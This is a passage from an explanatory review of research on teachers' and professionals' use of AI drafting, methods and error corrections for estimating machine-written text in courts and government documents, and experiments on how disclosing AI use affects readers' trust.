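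Students also took a blind-graded test on the material after revising, and scores did not differ significantly between the groups. The AI-assisted comments probably helped students improve their essays, perhaps simply because students received more comments, but there is no sign that they learned more economics.

Many teachers can choose whether to comment on students' work. Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, studied this choice in a university machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. After a teaching assistant graded a homework answer, software randomly showed either a draft comment or nothing. The teaching assistants commented on about 32% of answers when they had a draft and about 22% when they did not.

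AI saved them no time here. They spent an average of 11 seconds more on each answer that came with a draft, which works out at roughly 100 seconds for each additional comment:

10.55 seconds ÷ 0.108 extra comments per answer ≈ 98 seconds

Some of that time went on reading drafts they never used. They also wrote more because writing took less effort, as a manager might send more emails, though here the extra writing is probably welcome. In a blind comparison of 105 pairs of comments on answers with equal scores, course experts preferred the AI-assisted comment in 65 pairs and the unaided comment in 4, usually because the preferred comment was more specific. But students rated both kinds at about 3.5 out of 5.

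The assistants' interest in the drafts faded over the semester. They used a draft in 60% of their comments on the first assignment that had drafts and in 34% of their comments on the last. One assistant stopped reading the drafts near the end because they just needed to finish the grading.

In both trials a person decided what to send, so the results do not apply to comments that come straight from a model. Evidence on such comments is mixed. *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Er and colleagues in which students in a programming course improved their work more after an instructor's feedback than after GPT-4's, without knowing which they had received. Kaliisa and colleagues' meta-analysis of 41 studies found no significant overall difference in learning between AI and human feedback. Results varied widely between studies, so the average is a poor guide to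 any particular course.

### What students think when they learn the source

Nazaretsky and colleagues asked students to rate comments written by people and by AI, then told them which were which and asked them to rate the comments again. According to *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, students rated the same AI comments lower once they knew the source, especially for genuineness.

Students may value a comment less if they think a computer wrote it, but still learn from it. In a 2009 experiment by Lipnevich and Smith, telling students that a computer rather than an instructor had written the detailed comments on their essays had little effect on their performance. But in a follow-up study, some students who thought a computer had written the comments discounted the praise. This is reasonable, since students can use a correction whoever wrote it, but praise from a computer does not tell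 them that anyone liked the essay.

Students may also doubt that a teacher wrote the comments that carry the teacher's name. In *Same Feedback, Different Source*, Morris and Maes (2026) studied a version of this situation with 148 adults taking an online coding tutorial. Everyone received feedback from Claude Sonnet 4, but the researchers told 50 participants that it came from a human teaching assistant and told the others the truth.

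Of those 50 people, 23 did not believe the feedback came from a human assistant. They later wrote simpler programs than people who knew the feedback came from AI. Those who did believe it came from a human spent longer on the tutorial than people who waited equally long for feedback labeled as AI, but this difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing several outcomes.

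The result for the doubters is suggestive at best. Participants decided for themselves whether to believe the label, and those who doubted it may have been less engaged to begin with, although the researchers found no differences in the background measures they checked. Writing code for an online study also differs greatly from writing an essay for a teacher students see every week. Still, the experiment closely resembles undisclosed drafting, and it gives teachers some reason to think that feedback under a human name is worse than feedback honestly labeled as AI if nobody believes a human wrote it.

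Teachers cannot assume that students will miss AI-written feedback. In *A Comparative Study of Technical Writing Feedback Quality* (2026), students in a writing course correctly identified every comment as human or AI, probably because the AI comments were formulaic and the instructor's were personal. Students in an operating systems course identified about 70% correctly. By contrast, most of the nine students interviewed by Mahinpei and colleagues could not tell when an assistant had used an AI draft. The assistants had often edited the drafts, which probably made the AI text harder to spot.

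### How often teachers edit the drafts

*Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) examines logs from Tutoria, a platform on which a model drafts comments on students' short answers. The logs cover 117 teachers and 1,349 drafts, from both controlled studies and ordinary classes. Teachers sent 78% of the drafts unchanged, and about half of the teachers never edited one. When teachers did edit a draft, they usually shortened it.

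A teacher who sent a draft unchanged may still have considered the student's work. On Tutoria, teachers first mark an answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect, and the model uses that judgment in its draft, so they had presumably looked at the answer. The drafts averaged only 43 words, and many may have needed no changes. Teachers also handled an average of only 11 or 12 drafts each, so someone who saw only a few could easily have found nothing to fix. The logs don't show whether a teacher read a draft and agreed with it or sent it without reading it.

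### What teachers in Punjab delegate

Interviews can help explain why teachers give some kinds of writing to AI and do the rest themselves. For *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026), researchers in Lahore interviewed 13 teachers, four administrators and one student in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. Six of the teachers worked in government schools, five in private schools, one in a school run by a nonprofit and one in a vocational institute. Most of the teachers used general-purpose chatbots, with few rules from their schools.

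The researchers classified each teacher's position on 12 tasks. The table shows the number of teachers in each category for ten of those tasks. "Draft or more" includes teachers who would edit or review a draft and those who would accept near-final text.

| Task | No AI | Ideas or checking only | Draft or more | Unclear | What teachers check it against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesson plans | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Syllabus |
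| Quizzes and tests | 0 | 4 | 9 | 0 | Textbook |
| Presentations | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 | Syllabus |
| Worksheets | 0 | 2 | 7 | 4 | Pupils' level and language |
| Marking quizzes | 3 | 3 | 6 | 1 | Rubric or answer key |
| Feedback to students | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 | Rubric and own reading of the work |
| Report-card comments | 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | Knowledge of the student's progress |
| Messages to parents | 2 | 2 | 3, plus 1 for some messages | 5 | Relationship with the family |
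| Encouragement | 11 | 0 | 2 | 0 | The student's circumstances |
| Learning objectives | 1 | 10 | 0 | 2 | Teacher's own goals |

Farooq and colleagues conclude that teachers delegate part of a task to a model when they can check the output against an external standard, such as a textbook or rubric, that defines a correct result. They call this standard-anchored delegation. For example, a computer science teacher asked a model for a 12-question test and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI for tests because he could catch the questions that didn't match. Another teacher accepted AI marking of written work only if the model had the full rubric.

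One science teacher twice failed to teach an unfamiliar topic with AI support and succeeded only after going back to the textbook. In the English trial, teachers who were less confident in their subject saved more time with ChatGPT, but Poet and Aston warn that checking its output may be a bigger task for them. The teachers who save the most time with AI drafts may therefore be the least able to judge them.

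The same idea could explain why teachers who accepted AI lesson plans would not let AI draft the learning objectives, since they judge the rest of the plan by those objectives. But the interviewers had asked about using AI to format objectives, so it is not surprising that ten teachers limited AI to formatting, suggestions or checking. A question about drafting objectives might have produced different answers.

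Encouragement is a harder test for the theory. Eleven of the 13 teachers would not use AI to write it. Farooq and colleagues argue that the relevant standard is the teacher's knowledge of the student, which is not in any rubric. The two exceptions fit this account. One told the model about the student's situation before asking for a draft, and the other weighed the model's suggestions against the student's situation. For the other 11, the researchers accept that a simpler explanation may be better: these teachers may believe that encouragement has to come from them, no matter how well they could check an AI version.

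Marking quizzes did not fit the pattern either. Although an answer key provides a clear standard, only one of the six government-school teachers accepted substantial AI help with marking, compared with four of the five private-school teachers. Those who refused said that marking was the teacher's own work, or that students would see AI marking as a shortcut. Farooq and colleagues therefore treat a standard as necessary but not sufficient for delegation, because teachers also keep work that students expect to see them do.

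Private schools offered more training and support, which may explain part of the difference. But government-school teachers generally had larger classes and more duties outside teaching, so they had more to gain from faster marking. That makes their concern about visible effort more believable.

The evidence on messages to families is limited because five teachers' positions were unclear from the interviews. One teacher kept parent meetings face to face. Another thought that parents who found out AI had written a message would take it as a sign of indifference to their child. The researchers interviewed no parents, so nobody has checked whether this fear is justified in these schools.

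With only 13 teachers, a change of mind by two or three could alter several rows of the table. One researcher assigned all the codes, and nobody observed the teachers, who described what they did or would do. They consistently made their own review a condition of using AI. The teachers on Tutoria may well have felt the same, but they sent more than three-quarters of their drafts unchanged.

### Disclosure as a report of review

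Farooq and colleagues also asked participants whether a teacher who edits AI-drafted feedback on a weak essay should tell the student. Their answers depended on what they thought students would conclude. One teacher would always tell students, reasoning that they recognize AI text anyway. Another expected students to dismiss the feedback as entirely AI-generated, but would willingly disclose AI marking based on a rubric, since the teacher could explain the method. A third objected to disclosure on welcome notes and personal remarks, which are supposed to show care.

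The one student interviewed cared mainly about whether the teacher had read the work. The student accepted AI wording if it expressed the teacher's own assessment, but rejected comments that a teacher had pasted in without reading. Finding out about undisclosed AI use would give the student a reason to seek help from someone else.

Farooq and colleagues conclude that people treat disclosure as a report on whether the teacher reviewed the work. "Written with AI" doesn't make this clear, and a suspicious student will probably assume the teacher did not review it. The researchers suggest that teachers instead say which rubric they used and which comments they rewrote, with help from software that records their edits.

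The proposal is sensible, but nobody has tested whether it increases trust, and the finding behind it relies on one student and teachers' guesses about many others. A record of edits would also be blank whenever a teacher read a good draft and changed nothing. If most drafts go out unchanged, as on Tutoria, a short remark about something specific in the student's essay would be better evidence that the teacher had read it.

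### The Northeastern complaint

*The professors are using ChatGPT, and some students aren't happy about it* (Hill, 2025) reports on a dispute at Northeastern University in Boston. In February 2025, a senior named Ella Stapleton found an instruction in the lecture notes for a business course telling ChatGPT to "be more detailed and specific". The lecturer's slides contained misspellings and pictures of office workers with extra body parts. The syllabus barred students from using AI without authorization.

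Stapleton filed a formal complaint about the undisclosed AI use and other aspects of the teaching, and asked for a refund of her tuition for the course, which was more than $8,000. The university refused in May, the day after her graduation ceremony.

The lecturer, Rick Arrowood, said he had run his existing class materials through ChatGPT and two other AI tools to freshen them. The results looked great at a glance, and he noticed the flaws only when university officials asked about the materials. He had posted them online for students but not used them in class. Arrowood now thinks lecturers should tell students when and how they use AI. Labeling the slides would have addressed the complaint about secrecy without correcting their flaws. Northeastern's policy also requires people to check AI output for "accuracy and appropriateness", according to The Huntington News' *Northeastern AI policies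 under spotlight after viral New York Times article*.

Most of the professors Hill contacted saw nothing wrong with AI-generated notes and slides, and one compared using them to using a publisher's lesson plans. They disagreed about using AI to help grade students' work.

Hill also describes a student at Southern New Hampshire University who got an A on an anthropology essay. Along with the grade, her professor had accidentally posted an exchange with ChatGPT that included a request for "really nice feedback". The student concluded that the professor had not read the essay. The professor said she did read her students' essays and used ChatGPT only as a guide, which the university allowed. After a second professor appeared to use ChatGPT for feedback, the student transferred to another university.

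## Estimating how much professional text is machine-written

Some researchers estimate how common model-written text is by looking for signs of AI in the text itself. Surveys cannot measure how common it is because they count the people who use AI, not the text they send. Nor can chance discoveries like those of the students at Northeastern and Southern New Hampshire, who found traces of ChatGPT in their professors' course materials. Researchers either classify documents one at a time with a detector or estimate the AI share of a whole collection from its word frequencies.

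### Detectors that classify single documents

An AI-text detector is software, usually trained on examples of human and AI writing, that estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. Suvanto, McGlinchey and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts*, built one for written statements from the British parliament and motions from the Swedish one. They had a model summarize 1,400 texts in each language from before ChatGPT, then had models write new texts from the summaries. They trained the detector to tell the originals from the AI versions. When they applied it to recent texts, they found a steady rise in AI use in both parliaments from 2022 onward.

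A detector can wrongly flag human writing (a false positive) or miss AI writing (a false negative). Its detection rate is the share of AI-written documents that it flags. Raising the threshold for flagging a document reduces false positives but lets more AI text through.

False positives are easier to measure than missed AI text, because almost nobody used a language model for professional writing before ChatGPT. If a detector flags 3% of reports from 2019, its false-positive rate on such reports is about 3%. Researchers can estimate the detection rate by generating AI reports and counting how many the detector catches, but professionals may use other models, write longer prompts and edit the results.

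### Word frequencies in whole collections

Language models use some words more often than people do, so a collection's vocabulary shifts as more of its text comes from models. Suppose the word "underscore" appears in 1% of press releases written by people and 6% of those written by AI. If it appears in 2% of this year's press releases, then:

AI share = (2% − 1%) ÷ (6% − 1%) = 20%

Researchers look for the mixture of human and AI text that best matches the frequencies of many words in a collection. They get the human frequencies from documents written before ChatGPT and the AI frequencies from text they generate with AI themselves. This gives an estimate of the AI-written share of the whole collection, but doesn't show whether any particular press release was AI-written.

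In *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this method to about 537,000 corporate press releases, 687,000 consumer complaints and 304 million job postings from January 2022 to September 2024. By the end of that period, models had written or modified up to 24% of the text in corporate press releases, roughly 18% in complaints about financial companies and just under 10% in job postings by small firms.

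Estimated growth had leveled off by 2024, though this may be partly due to the method, which works only if the researchers' AI samples resemble the AI text people send. If newer models use different vocabulary, or writers learn to delete words typical of AI, the estimate can stay flat while use keeps rising.

Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, give more recent figures, though for governments rather than businesses. They ran 3,068 American and Chinese government documents through Pangram, a commercial detector that divides each document into sections and reports what fraction of the text looks AI-generated. Pangram flagged almost no text in documents from 2021, but in those from early 2026 it flagged an average of 5% of the text in the American sources and 7% in the Chinese ones.

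The averages are imprecise, with a confidence interval of 1% to 11% for the American sources. Essays in *Military Review*, a US Army journal, averaged 10% AI text. Press releases from the White House science office showed none, but the 2026 sample included only five of them. Pangram also helped fund the study.

Atkinson and O'Bryan also cite work by Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, on clinical trial registry entries, prepared remarks on earnings calls and federal court opinions.

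### Federal court complaints

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, randomly selected 200 federal civil complaints for each year from 2019 to 2026 and ran all 1,600 through Pangram. They counted a complaint as a hit if Pangram gave a probability above zero that AI had generated its contents.

| Year filed | Complaints flagged | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2022 | 1 of 800 | 0.1% |
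| 2023 | 2 of 200 | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 7 of 200 | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 21 of 200 | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | 36 of 200 | 18.0% |

The upward trend is clear, but the individual figures are rough. The detector flagged 36 of the 200 complaints from 2026, so the 95% confidence interval for that year is about 13% to 24%, before allowing for any detector errors.

The sample includes complaints by lawyers and by people representing themselves. It comes from a public archive where users of a browser extension upload court documents. Many of those users are lawyers, journalists and legal researchers, so Shah and Levy think the sample underrepresents complaints by self-represented people. If self-represented people use AI more than lawyers do, the true share for all federal complaints would be above 18%.

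Shah and Levy do not give separate rates for lawyers and self-represented people, so we cannot tell from the 18% how often lawyers file AI-drafted complaints. Suppose self-represented people filed 30 of the 200 complaints from 2026. If 10 of those 30 were among the 36 flagged complaints, lawyers would have filed the other 26, or 15% of their 170 complaints. If 25 of the 30 were flagged, lawyers would have filed only 11 of the flagged complaints, or 6% of their total.

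### The Georgetown critique

Shah and Levy also found that, excluding cases brought by prisoners, the self-represented share of federal civil cases rose from a long-term average of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. They link this rise to AI. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* disputes that link and the use of a detector to support it.

The critique offers other reasons why more people might sue without a lawyer. Household debt has grown, and federal agencies that used to bring consumer and civil rights cases have cut back. Self-represented filings also rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012, long before ChatGPT. These objections are reasonable. Shah and Levy say they have not identified a causal effect, yet they call the increase "technology-driven" in their conclusion.

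Economic hardship does not fully explain the increase either. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver, which courts grant to people who cannot afford the filing fee, fell from 42% before ChatGPT to 36% afterwards. If poverty were the main cause, we would expect that share to rise.

Georgetown Law points out that the benchmark Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy did not include legal text. But the 800 complaints from before 2023 are legal text, and Pangram flagged only one of them as machine-written. Even allowing for chance, that suggests a false-positive rate below about 0.7% on complaints like these. Lawyers probably wrote most of them, so the rate may be higher for self-represented people, especially those who write English as a second language. Georgetown Law cites research in which detectors were more likely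 to flag second-language writers.

The older complaints cannot show how much AI text Pangram misses. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing reduced a detector's accuracy from 70.3% to 4.6%. This is a good reason to doubt the exact figure of 18%, and it suggests that the figure is too low.

The critique also wrongly describes all 1,600 complaints as filings by self-represented people. Lawyers filed some of them, so the figure is not evidence about self-represented people alone.

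### Complaints by people without lawyers

Cohen-Sasson studied self-represented people separately, using 12,842 of their federal complaints from two broad categories of cases. The study scored each complaint on three features that are common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, words typical of AI models, and a varied vocabulary. It then compared the share of high-scoring complaints before and after ChatGPT's release.

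After ChatGPT's release, the share of complaints with high scores was 13.9 percentage points higher among those that people wrote freely and 4.3 points higher among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for AI prose. For the free-form complaints, a looser threshold gives a rise of 15.4 points and a stricter one gives 10.3. These figures are averages for the period from the release to September 2025, so they include many months when few people used AI.

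Stanford researchers reported much higher figures for state courts in November 2026. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, the share of complaints with signs of AI drafting rose from near zero in 2022 to more than a third in 2026 among those they examined from Santa Clara County, California. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) gives a similar share for San Francisco and notes that the figures exclude debt collection cases.

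Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026) reports the Santa Clara results by type of filer. The share of complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026 among self-represented people, and was about a third among lawyers in 2026. The lawyers' figure is the most useful one here for professional writing because it covers documents that lawyers signed and filed.

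The Stanford researchers also showed that such estimates can easily be wrong. One detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same set of Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. Legal writing has a narrow vocabulary and much standard wording, which leaves fewer differences for a detector to pick up. Pangram and another detector, EditLens, either failed to detect AI text in legal documents automatically or needed extensive tuning.

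The researchers calibrated their detectors on nearly 1,000 filings that AI had almost certainly helped write, because judges had found fake citations in them. They then estimated what share of recent complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT. Stanford HAI calls the estimates conservative. That seems right, because people who cite invented cases have probably done little editing, so the detectors may miss AI drafts that were carefully revised.

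| Text | What the figure measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Corporate press releases, late 2024 (Liang and colleagues) | Share of text | Up to 24% |
| US government documents, early 2026 (Atkinson and O'Bryan) | Average share of text | 5% |
| Federal complaints, early 2026 (Shah and Levy) | Complaints with any AI text | 18% |
| Self-represented people's free-form federal complaints, late 2022 to 2025 (Cohen-Sasson) | Rise in high-scoring complaints | 13.9 points |
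| Self-represented people's complaints, Santa Clara, 2026 (Focal News) | Complaints with signs of AI | 72% |
| Lawyers' complaints, Santa Clara, 2026 (Focal News) | Complaints with signs of AI | About a third |

The share of text that is AI-written is not comparable to the share of documents that contain AI-written text. If AI wrote one of every four paragraphs in each press release, the share of text would be 25%, but the share of documents would be 100%.

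Timing explains part of the gap between 13.9 points and 72% for self-represented people, since the Santa Clara figure was only 19% in 2024. Silicon Valley residents may also be unusually quick to use AI. The AI-drafted complaints that each method misses probably explain another part.

### Correcting for detector errors

If researchers know how often a detector makes each kind of error, they can estimate the true share of AI documents in a collection:

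true share = (flagged share − false-positive rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-positive rate)

Statisticians call this the Rogan-Gladen correction. It works like the calculation for "underscore", but with the detector's flag in place of the word. The subtraction in the numerator removes the flags that human writing would produce anyway, and the division accounts for the AI documents that the detector misses.

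For the 18% of federal complaints that Pangram flagged in 2026, suppose first that it performs about as well on legal text as in the benchmark, where it missed between 0.5% and 3.8% of AI text. With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and a detection rate of 97%:

(18% − 0.1%) ÷ (97% − 0.1%) ≈ 18.5%

Now suppose legal writing is much harder for it, so that it flags 1% of human complaints and catches only half of the AI ones:

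(18% − 1%) ÷ (50% − 1%) ≈ 34.7%

The same 36 flagged complaints therefore imply a true share of under a fifth or over a third, depending on which set of rates is used. The second set is an assumption, because nobody has measured Pangram's detection rate on real federal complaints, but Stanford's difficulties with legal text make it hard to dismiss.

False positives matter more when the flagged share is small. In 2023, Pangram flagged 1.0% of complaints. If its false-positive rate were also 1%, the corrected share for that year would be zero.

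Cohen-Sasson's 13.9-point figure comes from subtraction alone and doesn't account for AI-written complaints that the scoring method misses. If the method flags 5% of human-written complaints and 50% of AI-written ones, the true share would be 13.9 ÷ (50 − 5), or about 31%.

A detector's error rate can also vary within a collection. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested six detectors and estimated their errors separately for English and other languages and for texts of different lengths. Its final ranges include the uncertainty about those errors. Studies of professional writing would benefit from doing the same, since a detector that works well on long reports may do badly on a four-line email.

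### What a detected share leaves open

Even an accurate estimate of the share of machine-written text would not measure how much of the drafting was undisclosed. A lawyer may have disclosed the AI use to the client, or to the court in a separate document. Detection is a closer measure of undisclosed use in the parliamentary texts, because Suvanto and colleagues found that official publications rarely mention AI. A flagged document may also contain too little AI text to count as undisclosed drafting.

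The evidence on quality is mixed. Cohen-Sasson found that free-form complaints flagged for AI use cited more legal authorities, but courts dismissed 61% of them, compared with 54% of the others. Citing more authorities does not necessarily make a case stronger, but these figures do not show that AI made the complaints worse. Flagged complaints came more often from first-time filers, who may have done worse anyway, and the comparison leaves out cases still open.

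Shah and Levy found little change in the results of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days. Dismissals rose from about 60% to 63% and settlements from 20% to 23%, while losses fell from 19% to 13%. If AI drafts were much worse than what people used to write themselves, results should have worsened more clearly as those drafts became more common. Dan Ho, a co-author of the Stanford study, told Focal News that AI could improve complaints by people who otherwise have little access to legal knowledge.

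Detectors, like the Tutoria logs, cannot show whether anyone reviewed a draft that was sent out unchanged. Editing makes AI text harder to detect, so flagged documents have probably been rewritten less than other AI-assisted ones. But a draft may need little rewriting because it was already good.

Detectors also miss a lot of AI use. A lawyer might ask a model to find the weak point in an argument and then write every sentence without it. This partly explains why over 80% of lawyers in some surveys say they use AI, while only about a third of lawyers' complaints in Santa Clara show signs of it.

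### Why a flag is weak evidence against one writer

Researchers can subtract the expected number of false positives from a total, but they cannot tell which flagged documents are false positives. Suppose a company screens 1,000 reports, 200 of them written by AI, with a detector that catches 90% of AI reports and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. The detector would flag 180 AI reports and 16 human ones, so about 8% of accusations based on its results would be false.

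If the company has banned AI and most people comply, the same detector's flags become much less reliable. With only 20 AI-written reports among the 1,000, it flags 18 of them and about 20 human-written ones. More than half of the flagged reports would be human-written, even though the detector's error rates have not changed.

Detector errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly across writers. A detector may repeatedly flag human-written work by someone who has a formulaic style or learned English as an adult, so three flagged reports from the same person are not three independent pieces of evidence.

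An accusation of submitting AI-generated text may be unclear because researchers have no consistent definition of the term, as Geng and Poibeau (2025) point out in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*. Some definitions include anything a machine has modified, which would cover a report that a consultant wrote in Portuguese and had a model translate. Geng and Poibeau argue that even a fairly accurate detector is a risky basis for discipline, and that people should treat its results only as a reference. Atkinson and O'Bryan likewise recommend reporting overall trends and avoiding confident claims about single documents.

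A manager who needs to know how an employee produced a report can ask for the notes and earlier drafts, and ask the employee to explain the report's conclusions. An employee who used AI but checked the work properly should also be able to explain them, and that usually matters more to the client than who wrote the sentences.

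## How colleagues and clients judge AI-assisted writing

A detector's flag proves little about a single document, so colleagues and clients mostly depend on the writer to tell them about AI use. In most experiments, readers trust a writer less once they learn that AI was involved. This loss of trust or esteem, called the disclosure penalty, gives writers a reason not to mention AI use that their readers would like to know about.

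### The cost of telling people

For *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona ran 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. In every experiment, participants placed less trust in people who disclosed AI use than in those who did not. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16% when they learned that the professor used AI for grading, investors trusted firms 18% less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less when the designers disclosed it (Ober, *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, 2025).

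These percentages describe average ratings, not the share of people who lost trust, and they depend on how the researchers number the scale. If trust falls from 5 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 7, it falls by 20%. If the same scale is numbered from 0 to 6, the same drop is from 4 to 3, or 25%.

Disclosing AI use lowered trust even when people said that AI had only proofread the work or that a person had reviewed its output. These statements were compared with no disclosure, so they may still reduce trust less than a bare admission does. Trust fell whether disclosure was voluntary or mandatory. The drop was smaller, but still present, among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

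Disclosing AI use reduced trust, but Schilke told Ober that trust "drops even further" when a third party reveals it, for example after running a detector. *How the Source of AI Disclosure Shapes Psychological Mechanisms and User Responses* (Choi and Zo, 2026) reports a similar pattern in preliminary results from 60 participants, who lost more trust and felt more betrayed when they learned of the AI use from other people than from the system itself. A reader who learns of AI use from a third party also learns that the writer didn't disclose it, and the writer loses the chance to explain how much the AI did.

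### Why disclosure lowers trust

Schilke and Reimann's explanation is that disclosing AI use makes the work seem less legitimate, meaning less appropriate for someone in that role. People still expect professionals to do their own writing and thinking, and disclosure draws attention to a departure from that expectation.

Schilke and Reimann, in *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), tested this explanation with 94 people who imagined working for a warehouse company. Everyone read a notice from the managing director dismissing a coworker. Half of them saw that the director had drafted it with ChatGPT, and the rest saw only a loading symbol. Trust in the director averaged 2.38 among those who saw that ChatGPT was used and 2.81 among the rest.

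Researchers often express such a gap in standard deviations, a measure of how widely individual ratings vary. This makes results from different scales easier to compare:

effect size = (2.81 − 2.38) ÷ 0.945 ≈ 0.46

An effect of 0.46 is moderate. If we picked one person at random from each group, the person who saw no disclosure would be more trusting about 63% of the time, compared with 50% if disclosure made no difference. The estimate comes from only 94 participants, so the true effect could be close to zero or almost twice as large.

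People who saw the disclosure also thought the director's way of working was less typical, and that the director was less committed to the job and less authentic. The researchers propose that readers first notice something unusual, which makes them question the person's effort and sincerity. The experiment shows that disclosure changed all of these judgments, but the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't show they happened in that order.

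If surprise does come first, the penalty should shrink as AI drafting becomes ordinary. That seems likely for a routine status report but less likely for a dismissal notice, since an employee may object to a machine-written one even if such notices become common. Schilke and Reimann say in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025) that it is unclear whether the penalty will fade.

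People also disagree about whether AI use is a problem. In the same 2026 paper, researchers asked 130 people about an acquaintance who uses ChatGPT to screen job applicants. Of these, 76 had concerns about whether this was socially appropriate and 54 did not. Average trust can therefore fall because a smaller group of readers minds a great deal, even when a large group does not mind.

### How much help readers accept

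In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins had 547 participants read a message in favor of remote work, either as a work email or as a social media post. Participants then learned that the sender, "JT", had written it alone, had used AI to help refine and present the ideas, or had left it entirely to AI without oversight. They rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

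| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI help | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone, without oversight | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the work email, AI help made no statistically significant difference to trust. Leaving the email entirely to AI lowered trust by 1.42 points, a large drop of about 1.1 standard deviations. Participants' willingness to use the information in the email followed the same pattern, at 5.55 with no AI, 5.46 with AI help and 4.23 when AI wrote the whole email.

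The result for AI help is encouraging for professionals who use AI to polish their emails, but the experiment did not compare disclosing AI use with saying nothing. The researchers told the first group that JT had used no AI, an assurance that ordinary emails don't include. The third condition is also extreme, because participants learned that JT had not supervised the text at all. The experiment did not test cases somewhere between the second and third conditions, such as a lawyer who has a model draft an advice letter and then checks every line.

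Participants also rated the importance of disclosure at 5.40 out of 7, where 4 was neutral. They did not expect a disclosure to make them think worse of a text, averaging 4.17 on a scale where higher numbers meant a more positive reaction. Yet people who had just learned about AI involvement generally gave lower ratings. Sahebi and colleagues call this a disclosure paradox.

It is less paradoxical than the name suggests, because some participants wanted disclosure so that they could judge a text for themselves, and a reader who asks how an email was written may well intend to give it less weight if nobody checked it. But writers who disclose AI use can still expect some readers who wanted the disclosure to hold it against them.

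The kind of message also affects how readers judge the writer. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2026) had 261 people in Japan rate the writer of each of several texts, such as a thank-you letter, a news report and an equipment tutorial. They then told participants that AI had generated or edited between 0% and 100% of each text, and asked for new ratings. The percentages were invented, and AI had written all of the texts.

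Participants generally gave writers lower ratings for trustworthiness, care, competence and likability after learning that AI had been used, especially for social and interpersonal writing. They said the texts now seemed less sincere or showed less effort, or that AI was out of place in that context. Participants who knew more about AI were more tolerant of its use, and some appreciated it. Asking the same questions twice may have encouraged participants to change their answers. Participants had also already formed an impression of the writer, so the study is closer to discovering AI use later than to being told upfront.

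Sahebi and colleagues describe a 2024 study in which Coman and Cardon found that readers rated workplace messages as less sincere and caring when they knew the sender had used AI, particularly ChatGPT. They also describe Glikson and Asscher's finding that apology emails seemed less authentic when the sender had used AI, and that recipients were less willing to forgive. A manager probably risks little by disclosing AI use in a note about parking, but disclosing it in an apology could defeat the apology's purpose.

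### When nobody mentions AI

Several experiments that didn't tell readers about AI use found no penalty for it. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two models revise six real posts from before 2020. Each of 214 participants rated one original and three revised posts, without labels. AI revision changed average trustworthiness ratings by 0.016 points on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.13).

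When the researchers then asked who had written each post, participants were right 49% of the time, wrong 38% of the time and undecided the rest of the time. Asking the model not to sound like AI did not make its posts harder to recognize. Readers identified 45% of those posts as AI-altered, compared with 39% of the posts produced by a simple request to refine the text.

The average combines prompts that had different results. When one prompt asked the model to add an idea that was not in the original post, readers rated the resulting posts as more trustworthy than those from the simple request, although no human author had supplied or checked the idea. A consultant who asks a model to make a project update "more engaging" could similarly gain trust from a claim they never meant to make.

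Readers who don't know AI helped write a text may also form a different impression of its writer. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political issues. A model then wrote another version from each person's opinion rating, notes or full paragraph, and the writers could edit it. About 10,000 other people rated both versions without knowing which was which.

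The AI versions made the same writers seem 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points friendlier on a 100-point scale. Their paragraphs seemed clearer and much more informative. The odds that readers would place a writer in a higher education category were about five times as high. But the writers also seemed more extreme in their opinions, which most of them said they did not want. The writers still preferred the AI version 63% of the time and edited it only 23% of the time. Warning a new group of writers about these changes did not make them edit more.

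The effect on confidence was largest for people who had seemed unsure in their own words. Those near the bottom of the range gained 18 points, while those near the top gained fewer than three. This can mislead a reader who relies on tone. If a junior associate's hesitant note about a weak argument comes out sounding certain, the partner loses a warning to look more closely. These results come from political opinions, so the effect may differ in size for professional memos, but the risk seems real wherever a writer's doubts matter to the reader.

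In a follow-up with 8,798 readers, the more the AI had distorted a writer's image, the more readers trusted the AI-assisted writer and the more persuasive they found the AI text. An undisclosed AI draft can therefore earn a writer extra trust, which disclosure could take away.

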